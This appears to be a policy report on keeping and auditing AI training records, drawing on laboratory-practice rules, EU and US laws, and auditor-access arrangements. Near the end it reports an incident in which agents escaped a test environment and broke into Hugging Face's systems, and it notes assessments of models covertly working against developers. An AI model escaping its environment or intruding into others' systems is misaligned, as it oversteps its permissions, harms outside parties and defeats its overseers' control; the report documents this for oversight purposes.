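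Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) say in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States.

### What the rules require

The FDA published its rule, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, in December 1978 as Part 58 of its regulations. The rule took effect in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. EPA (1983) announced similar standards for pesticides and toxic substances on 1 November, less than two weeks after the IBT verdicts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted an international version in 1981 so that member countries could accept each other's test data. The current text is in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending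 Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998).

The EPA's rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations defines raw data as worksheets, records, memoranda and notes that both result from original observations and activities and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of" the study's report. Exact copies also count. The OECD's definition has only the first condition, so it also covers original records that aren't needed to check the report.

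Under the OECD's wording, a training run's raw data could include every rollout and every reading from every processor. Under the American wording, the developer could keep only what an auditor needs to reconstruct each claim in its system card. For the Apertus team's figure of 6 million GPU hours, that would include the scheduler log and the speed measurements. But a developer could then reduce what it has to keep by publishing less, so an auditor would also want a fixed list of claims that every report must make.

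The other rules protect these records from the start of a study to the end of storage.

Before a study begins, the laboratory must write a plan, and a named study director must sign and date it. The OECD calls an intended change to the plan an amendment and an unintended one a deviation. The study director has to justify and sign each amendment, and explain each deviation. Under these rules, the Marin team's decision to cut its batch size because it had fewer processors would have been an amendment, and accidentally switching off a filter for about 6,000 steps would have been a deviation.

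During the study, staff record data promptly, date each entry, and sign or initial it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give a reason and sign the change. Computer systems need an audit trail that keeps the same information. The study director signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data.

A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and checks that the final report matches the raw data. It also has access to the master schedule, a list of all the laboratory's studies. The unit reports to the laboratory's management, so it is less independent than an outside auditor. Under the FDA's rule, government inspectors can't normally demand the unit's findings, presumably so that staff feel free to write problems down. AI developers might want similar protection for the doubts their testers write down.

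After the study, the records go into an archive. FDA (2002) requires the archive to be indexed, run by a named person and open only to authorised staff. The laboratory must also keep samples of the substance it tested for as long as they remain fit for evaluation. The OECD leaves retention periods to national authorities. The FDA's basic minimum is two years after it approves the product or five years after it receives the results, whichever is shorter. Such a rule would have let a laboratory throw away the records of a study submitted in early 1971 before the FDA's inspectors arrived in June 1976.

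The FDA can inspect a laboratory and copy its records, and it won't consider a study if the laboratory refuses. It can disqualify a laboratory if violations have affected the validity of its studies and milder measures, such as a warning, would not be enough.

### Applying the rules to a training run

| Laboratory rule | Nearest match for an AI developer | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw data | Step logs, scheduler logs, grader inputs and test outputs | Software combines or discards many measurements before saving anything |
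| Sign a plan before starting | Planned settings, data and compute, with a registered forecast | Training is exploratory, and engineers may need to change settings within hours |
| Name a study director | One manager who signs for the run and its system card | Different teams may handle pre-training, post-training and testing |
| Sign entries and keep corrections visible | Dated code versions and write-once logs | Software writes almost all the entries |
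| Have independent staff check the report | People outside the training team who compare the system card with the logs | Few people outside the team may understand the logs |
| List every study | A complete list of runs from the experiment tracker | Thousands of small trials may matter little one by one |
| Identify the test substance and keep a sample | A hash and a stored copy of each tested checkpoint | A good match, if the developer also keeps software that can run it |
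| Put someone in charge of the archive | A restricted, indexed store with a log of who used it | Full training states are too bulky to keep them all |
| Keep records for a fixed period | A period that starts at release or retirement | Laws and licences may require the developer to delete some data |
| Allow inspection, and disqualify offenders | Auditors who can read the records and reject the results | Rejection matters only if the developer needs somebody to accept its evidence |

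Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers studies that measure the properties of a substance for a regulator. Safety tests of a finished model resemble these studies more closely than the training run does. A training run makes the thing to be tested, so it also resembles manufacturing, which has its own rules in the drug industry. A developer could therefore adopt GLP for its safety tests with few changes, but would have to adapt it more for training.

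GLP's approach could still suit training, even though training is exploratory. GLP doesn't cover most exploratory research, so a developer could reasonably keep simpler records of its small trials. For the main run, GLP would allow changes as long as somebody explained and signed them. Waiting for a signature could be expensive, though. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, leaving the 4,096 GPUs used for Apertus idle for an hour would cost about $8,200. A more practical rule would specify in advance what engineers may change in an emergency, such as the learning rate, and require them to record the reason before restarting the run. The study director could sign the next morning.

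The quantity of machine-made records is a bigger difference. If the software logged 100 values at each of the 1.1 million steps of Apertus 70B, it would produce 110 million entries. Signing one every second would take about three and a half years. Laboratories faced a smaller version of this problem when instruments began to record their own data. In response, the OECD makes named people responsible for the computer system, requires them to validate it, and has the system record any later change and who made it. For a training run, somebody could test the logging software before the run and sign for it. The quality assurance staff could then recalculate a random sample of entries from saved checkpoints and data.

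Developers would also have to decide which measurements count as original. A loss value in a log is usually an average that the software calculates from values on many processors. Keeping all of those values would rarely be worthwhile, but developers should record how the software calculates the average. Otherwise, a change to the formula could look like a change in the model.

The most serious mismatch is the cost of repeating the work, and it makes good records more important for a training run than for a rat study. The usual remedy for an unreliable study is to do it again. After the IBT fraud, the EPA required companies to replace invalid studies, which was slow but possible because the chemicals still existed and another laboratory could test them. Somebody else can also repeat a bad safety test of an AI model on the same weights. But if the records of how the developer trained the model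 are false or missing, a new training run would cost millions of dollars and produce a different model. Replaying parts of the original run is possible only if the developer saved the training states.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

GLP lets other people trace a study's conclusions back to the original observations. Critics say that regulators mistake this traceability for good science. Their main example is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. In 2008, Myers and colleagues complained that American and European regulators had declared BPA safe on the basis of a few industry-funded GLP studies, while giving little weight to hundreds of academic studies that reported harm at low doses.

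The most useful argument from Myers and colleagues concerns the positive control, a substance already known to have an effect. If it has no effect in an experiment, the experiment can't show that anything else is harmless. In two of the GLP studies, the positive control was a powerful synthetic oestrogen, and it had no effect. In a third, led by Rochelle Tyl, the natural hormone worked only at a very high dose. Myers and colleagues estimated that mice this insensitive would not respond to BPA below 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, far above the amounts people take in. They also thought that Tyl's laboratory had weighed other tissue along with the prostate, because the glands of its untreated mice weighed over 70 milligrams, while other laboratories reported about 40. A laboratory could make all of these mistakes while following every GLP rule.

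Five people from trade associations for chemicals, pesticides, oil, detergents and groceries replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that GLP should not be the only reason to accept or reject a study, but argued that it justifies giving a study more weight, because a regulator can examine all the raw data and reach its own conclusion. Reviewers for scientific journals usually see only a summary. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2010), they added that academic researchers could narrow this gap by publishing more of their data.

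Tyl also defended her work in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). She distinguished exploratory research from studies that follow official test guidelines, and discussed how those guidelines come to include new measurements.

A disagreement about the age of Tyl's mice supports both sides. Her published article said they were about 14 weeks old when examined. According to *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009), she told an FDA hearing that they were six months old and a German hearing that they were five. If that is right, GLP had not kept an error out of the published article. But GLP also required the laboratory to keep the original records, and anyone allowed to read them should have been able to determine the mice's age.

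Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Becker and his co-authors worked for associations whose members sold or used chemicals, while many of their critics had built careers on the research that regulators had set aside. The American agencies later tried to combine the two approaches. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* describes a joint programme that ran academic investigations alongside a guideline-compliant safety study. The FDA still considered BPA safe at current exposures, but the programme acknowledged the need to link the two kinds of research more effectively.

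Safety tests of AI models can fail in the way Myers and colleagues describe. A developer could record every prompt, answer and score from a test for dangerous capabilities, and still miss a capability because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. The records would help an auditor notice this, but would not make the test more sensitive. As a positive control, the developer could also test a model known to have the capability. The planted behaviours in AuditBench served a similar purpose for audits.

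### Fraud after the rules

The rules have not ended fraud. ENSSER, a network of scientists that campaigns on environmental issues, reminded European regulators of a fraud at another American contractor, Craven Labs, in the 1990s, when the FDA and the EPA both already had GLP rules in force. ENSSER also raised the case of LPT, a German laboratory accused of falsifying data, but an accusation is weaker evidence than an established fraud.

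Signatures and archives can't stop people from inventing a number and signing it, but they make fraud riskier because the signature identifies someone and the number has to agree with other records. IBT's invented body weights might have passed a check for completeness, but an inspector would have had a better chance of catching them by comparing them with feeding records, deaths and tissue samples. Auditors need to check a signed training log against other records in the same way.

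Neither side in the BPA dispute gives figures for how much fraud GLP has prevented, so the case for the rules rests mainly on what inspectors can do with the records.

### What AI developers could adopt

The strongest precedent in Good Laboratory Practice is the check of the final report against the raw data. Before a developer publishes a system card, someone outside the training team could list the record behind each number and recalculate a sample of the numbers. This would cost little compared with training and would catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. It would probably have caught the conflicting totals for Apertus's fine-tuning examples.

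A named study director who signs the report would also help, because an auditor would know whom to ask. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI explained why it had launched the update but didn't say who had approved it.

An auditor should also see the records before a model is released. The FDA found the faults in the naproxen study about three months after approving the drug, and the drug was still on sale nine months after the inspection. An AI model, too, is hard to withdraw once customers depend on it, and impossible to withdraw once its weights are public.

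The precedent does not support treating good records as a substitute for good tests. A regulator that accepted a model because its developer had followed the recording rules would repeat the mistake that Myers and colleagues saw in the approval of BPA. The EPA appears to have judged records and tests separately when it reviewed IBT's work. It first checked whether the raw data supported a report, and only then whether the study met the agency's scientific guidelines.

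## What present law requires developers to keep

The main AI laws of the European Union and the United States do not require developers to keep their training records. Most require a developer to describe its model in writing and, in some cases, to keep the description for several years. Laboratories, by contrast, must keep the raw data behind a safety study, so the FDA can ask for it during an inspection.

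| Law or code | What the developer must write or keep | How long | Who can see it | Underlying training records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical file | Description of the model, its training and its tests | Ten years for developers outside the EU | EU and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, data summary | Summary of the training content | No period in Article 53 | Everyone | No |
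| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Documentation form and risk-management records | Ten years | EU authorities, on request | Only where they form part of risk management |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Five years for redacted parts | Everyone, minus redactions | No |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of the training data | No period | Everyone | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Five years for redacted parts | Everyone, minus redactions | No |
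| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Similar documents, plus an annual audit report | Audit report: while a model is in use, plus five years | Auditors see more than the public | Auditors can see them, but developers needn't keep them |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Audit reports, and materials behind some of them | At least five years | Auditors and federal officials | Some |

### The EU's technical file

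Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to write a technical file and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, says the file must cover training, testing and evaluation results. The developer has to hand it over if the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include:

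- the model's design and number of parameters
- the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the type and origin of the data, the amount, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it
- the compute, training time and energy used.

Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing and fine-tuning. These items are all descriptions or totals, so a developer can supply them without keeping any logs or checkpoints. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the separate information that companies building products on the model get.

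Article 53 doesn't say how long the developer must keep the file. But Article 54 requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The public summary of training content is less detailed. The Commission's template covers the main data collections and the largest crawled websites, so a reader usually can't tell from the summary whether the developer trained on a particular document.

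Apertus is probably exempt from the technical file. Article 53 exempts models that have an open licence and public weights and pose no systemic risk, provided the developer also publishes information about their design and use. The team still needs a copyright policy and a public data summary. The exemption makes some sense for Apertus, whose team published much more than Annex XI requires, but another developer could qualify without publishing its logs or data.

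### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Transparency Chapter (European Commission, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. According to The Decoder, the form covers the model's design, training methods, data sources and energy use. Signatories have to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. An auditor could therefore see how the developer's account changed, including whether any figures changed after an investigation began.

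According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code's Safety and Security Chapter also requires developers of the most advanced models to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. These records could include the reasons for a launch decision, such as OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, if the developer treats the problem as a systemic risk. They wouldn't normally include the loss curve or reward scores from training.

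### What EU officials can demand

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for models released from August 2025 onwards. Enforcement for older models starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical file and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API (the connection that programs use to send prompts to a model) or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include giving misleading information or refusing access to the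 model.

These powers go well beyond Annex XI. An official could ask for a scheduler log or the scores from each grader. But a developer can hand over only what it still has, and it could have deleted the log long before the request without violating Annex XI.

### What an Annex XI file can't show

Suppose Northlake's Heron is a closed model the same size as Apertus 70B, and an official has only its Annex XI file. The file gives 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The official can multiply the first two figures by six to confirm the third. They can also see that the total is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, read why Northlake chose its optimiser, and compare the listed data sources with the public summary.

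Suppose Northlake also trained Heron on 1 trillion tokens from a source it had promised not to use, using another 4.2 × 10²³ operations, about 7% more. If Northlake left the extra training out of both totals, the figures would still agree. Even if it reported the true compute, the official might attribute the difference to estimation error, since the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error.

| The official's question | What the file provides | What would settle it |
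|---|---|---|
| Did the processors run for as long as Northlake says? | Northlake's total | Scheduler log |
| Did the filter remove the text it was meant to remove? | A description of the filter | Filtering code and the final data |
| When did Heron become able to help with cyberattacks? | Nothing | Checkpoints |
| Did Northlake abandon an earlier version that misled its testers? | Nothing, unless Northlake mentions it | Complete list of runs |
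| Did the safety tests use the released version? | At most, Northlake's statement | Hashes of the tested and released weights |

The file is still useful because it commits Northlake to specific figures. If the scheduler log later contradicts them, Northlake can't claim it never stated a total.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the redacted information for five years. For example, a developer that redacts a test score must keep the score, but doesn't have to keep the model's answers that produced it.

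In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Stored training records would make the companies' claims easier to check, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep them.

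California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources, the approximate amount of data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law doesn't require them to keep the data or the manifest behind the summary.

New York came closer to requiring developers to keep test records. As the governor first signed it in December 2025, the RAISE Act required developers to document and retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that the records had to be detailed enough for regulators and independent auditors to use. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

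The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the audit and the duty to keep test results. Its framework and transparency report are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and it has the same five-year rule for redacted information. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

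A new state office will receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It will also receive summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that large developers use internally. These are summaries too, but the office can make further rules on what developers must report or publish.

The amended Act could still protect training records indirectly. If a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Deleting certain checkpoints could be a violation if the developer had committed in its framework to keep them. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers therefore have a reason to keep old test results, which they might need to defend themselves if accused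 of making such a statement.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. California and New York had no equivalent when Illinois passed the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification.

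The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would have the auditor check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety and transparency requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer would have to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but could require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

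The developer has to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and keep the full version while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. It has no similar duty to keep the materials the auditor read. If an auditor asked in 2028 for the log of a 2026 run, the developer could say it had deleted the log, and the auditor could do little more than mention this in the report. If the developer had also banned auditors from copying materials, a later auditor might be unable to check the first one's conclusions.

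### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further, but it is only a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would assess their risk management and report at least every six months. Both the organisation and the developer would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.

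That phrase could cover some training records. If an assessor used three checkpoints to work out when a capability appeared, the developer would arguably have to keep those three but could delete all the others. The department could order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, but evidence that the first assessor hadn't used might be gone.

The bill also leaves record keeping out of its list of subsections whose violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This may be a drafting mistake, because the list includes a subsection that only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. The federal attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply, but the order couldn't recover records the developer had already deleted.

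The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). If Congress passed the bill, a weak federal rule on records could prevent a stronger state one.

### Does any of this cover checkpoints or logs?

Neither the enacted laws described here nor the EU's Code requires developers to keep intermediate checkpoints or training logs as such. The Code comes closest by asking them to keep risk-management records for ten years, but it is voluntary and leaves out most of what a training run produces. The FRONTIER Act's wording has no legal force yet.

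General law can sometimes fill the gap. In the United States, a company that receives a subpoena or can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. OpenAI probably has to keep many records about GPT-4o for this reason. But the duty starts only when the subpoena arrives or a lawsuit can reasonably be expected, and by then a developer may already have deleted the checkpoints from a run that finished a year earlier.

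### Should developers have to keep more?

The main argument for a retention duty is that the right to inspect records is of little use if developers can delete them first. Under present law, an auditor also can't infer much from a missing log, because developers have ordinary reasons to delete logs. If the law required developers to keep them, a missing log would be a violation. The duty would also apply to competitors, so a careful developer wouldn't be the only one creating evidence that lawyers could use against it.

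Industry groups worry about the burden and trade secrets. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said an earlier draft of the federal bill had an "aggressive auditing regime" that could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Storing records costs little compared with training. Staff time could burden a small developer, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover only frontier models, which take at least about 15 times as much compute to train as Apertus 70B.

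Security is a stronger objection, because a stolen checkpoint can be more dangerous than the released model. The FRONTIER Act could increase this risk by also requiring the assessor to keep supporting materials, which might put copies of the weights on a second company's computers. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the assessor keep only a hash while the developer stores the file.

A detailed rule could also become outdated. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. For instance, a rule to save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would suit Pythia but miss the graders and rollouts that matter in reinforcement learning. It could also miss the separate models that a developer merges into its final one.

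A better rule would require developers to keep whatever is needed to check the claims they publish, as American laboratories already must. It would also require them to keep a short fixed list of records, including the scheduler log, the list of runs and a hash of every checkpoint. The records on this list are small, and a thief couldn't use them to run the model. Regulators could decide separately which full checkpoints developers must keep, and revise that requirement as training methods change. The Commission can already amend Annex XI without a new law, but only to change what developers must document. Requiring them to preserve the files themselves would probably take new legislation.

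## Why developers withhold training records, and the access they offer instead

Current law rarely requires developers to keep training records, let alone publish them, so outsiders mostly see what a developer chooses to show. Developers have several reasons for withholding records, most of which are good arguments against publishing them but weaker arguments against letting an auditor read them in confidence. The compromises so far are therefore mostly about who may read the records, where, and what they may say afterwards.

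### Six reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" when it withheld details of how it built GPT-4. The concern is reasonable, since a configuration file could save a rival months of trial runs. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, according to people familiar with talks about such evaluators.

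Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but showing it to someone who has promised confidentiality usually doesn't. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and firms that test their security, as Brundage and colleagues point out. It is harder to protect a secret that an auditor may need to tell the public. For example, OpenAI kept secret its total amount of reinforcement learning, which readers needed to judge its grading mistake.

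Developers rarely give copyright liability as a reason for withholding records, although it is a strong motive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,100 per work, so a manifest listing a million pirated books could be worth billions to plaintiffs. It is the weakest of the six justifications for secrecy, because the secrecy would hide what the developer did. Confidentiality doesn't fully remove the risk, since a court can order an auditor to hand over notes. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking a narrower question, such as whether a filter for hazardous biology ran on all the data, which doesn't require a list of books.

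Security is a better reason for withholding records. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data from a model, or copy some of its abilities, by sending it prompts. Theft of the weights would be far worse. Export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see some of the information. OpenAI's terms for one outside assessment let it withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any training record, so an auditor should ask the developer which one applies to each refusal.

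Rollouts, web text and raters' work can all contain personal data. In its copyright case with the New York Times, OpenAI called the newspaper's demand for ChatGPT conversations an "invasion of user privacy". The court still ordered it to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These were users' conversations, not training records, but a developer could remove identifying details from its rollouts too. Removing names isn't always enough, because the rest of a text may identify someone.

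A practical objection is that audits take staff time. The people who can explain an old run are often working on the next one, and an auditor may need days of their help. The burden is smaller if the developer organises its records during the run instead of when an auditor arrives.

Finally, developers worry that outsiders will misread what they see. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate. A newcomer could easily mistake a harmless loss spike for a serious fault, or one engineer's angry message for the view of the whole team. But a developer doesn't need to approve a report to prevent such mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards to keep them from influencing the conclusions.

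None of these reasons applies equally to every record.

| Reason | Strongest for | Weakest for |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Configuration files, data mixtures, reward weights | Hashes |
| Copyright liability | Data manifests and stored text | Compute logs, loss curves |
| Security | Weights and full training states | Scheduler logs |
| Personal data | Rollouts, web text, raters' work | Step logs |
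| Staff time | Old checkpoints that need old software | Lists that software produces automatically |
| Misreading | Messages, single rollouts, unexplained spikes | Hashes and version numbers |

Security is a much weaker reason for a developer to withhold its scheduler log than to withhold its weights.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score in 2025 was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and the group of companies. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can sell models and still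 be open about how it made them, although IBM isn't competing at the frontier.

Laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data have had limited success so far. As of March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found no EU-mandated summaries from the leading developers. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, the state's summary law. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets without compensation and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

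The xAI case concerns publication. A developer that objects to publishing a summary because competitors would read it should object less to an auditor who reads the underlying records and publishes only a conclusion.

### Reading records without taking them away

Copyright lawsuits have produced some of the most detailed procedures for this. The lawyers suing a developer need to search its training data, and the developer doesn't want copies to leave the building. A typical inspection works as follows:

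1. The two sides agree on which lawyers and experts may see the data. Each of them signs a confidentiality undertaking.
2. The developer puts the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room. Visitors leave phones and cameras outside.
3. The visitors search the data with agreed software. They can take notes but not copy out the data.
4. If they need an extract as evidence, they ask for it, and a judge settles any dispute.

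Sometimes the developer provides a locked-down virtual machine instead of a room. The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's data this way in 2024. In November, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and results on one of the machines after more than 150 hours of searching. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the newspapers could not rely on them to determine where their articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested.

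An auditor working on a developer's computer runs the same risk, and should insist on a backup that the developer's staff can't change. Auditors also lack the lawyers' main advantage, which is that a judge can overrule a developer's refusal. An auditor invited by the developer can usually only complain or leave.

Many outside tests of models take place under confidentiality agreements. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to the test software and answers to a questionnaire. This access let METR study the model's behavior in depth. But METR doesn't list training data, logs or earlier checkpoints among the materials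 it received, so it had little evidence with which to check how OpenAI had trained the model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers. When two competitors plan to merge, a few people who make no business decisions read both companies' secrets and tell the rest only what they need to know. In an audit of Northlake's Heron model, a clean team could read the scheduler log and calculate the total compute. The other auditors would learn only whether, and by how much, the total differed from Northlake's claim. Different auditors could also examine different parts of the company, so that none saw the whole recipe. But auditors may miss a contradiction between two records if different people read them.

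### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. With one, a developer can keep its model secret from the tester, and the tester can keep its questions secret from the developer. The general method is:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run and agree on what it may output.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement that it is running that program and nothing else.
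3. After checking the statement, the developer supplies the encrypted model and the tester supplies the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, and only the agreed output leaves the enclave.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tried its PySyft software this way with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia H100 processors. The trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

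The same method could be useful for training records. A developer could load its training data into the enclave, the auditor could load a secret list of test questions, and the enclave would output only how many of the questions appear in the data. The count wouldn't show whether the developer loaded the real data or left some out, so the auditor would need to compare the data's hash with one the developer committed to before training. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still far too slow for a full training run.

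### The inquiry into OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The inquiry into OpenAI's most serious known incident shows how much access outsiders could get in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then investigated. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation and list its terms:

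- three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices
- they could address only seven questions, agreed in advance
- they could not send prompts to the main model involved
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

California's reporting law didn't cover the incident, so OpenAI had a good deal of control over these terms. It first offered two days of access and later invited the researchers back twice.

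Reuters reports that the researchers noticed gaps in the records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days, without the extra visits, its findings would have been based on incomplete records. An auditor who receives rollouts should therefore ask for a separate count, taken from the system that produced them.

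Eighteen researcher-days was also too little time for people to read so much material. According to Mother Jones, the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more time, the researchers could have checked more of this work themselves.

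METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that apart from these changes, nobody had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they said that when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. Most invited auditors must face this conflict, though they rarely describe it so frankly. Readers can't tell how the report would have differed if OpenAI had been obliged to admit the researchers, although this doesn't mean that the findings were wrong.

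### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators should have an advantage over visitors because they can follow a run as it happens, before the developer deletes anything, and ask the engineers what a puzzling entry means.

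Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Within three days, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

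The companies also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working for a rival at the same time. The monitoring might discourage engineers from speaking freely. The ban on working for rivals would protect secrets but could make it harder to find evaluators in a field with few qualified people.

Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported this, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

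OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the task, including checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation. The terms differ for each organisation.

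| Assessor | Subject | Records or access mentioned | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access "agreed" with OpenAI, without a list | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
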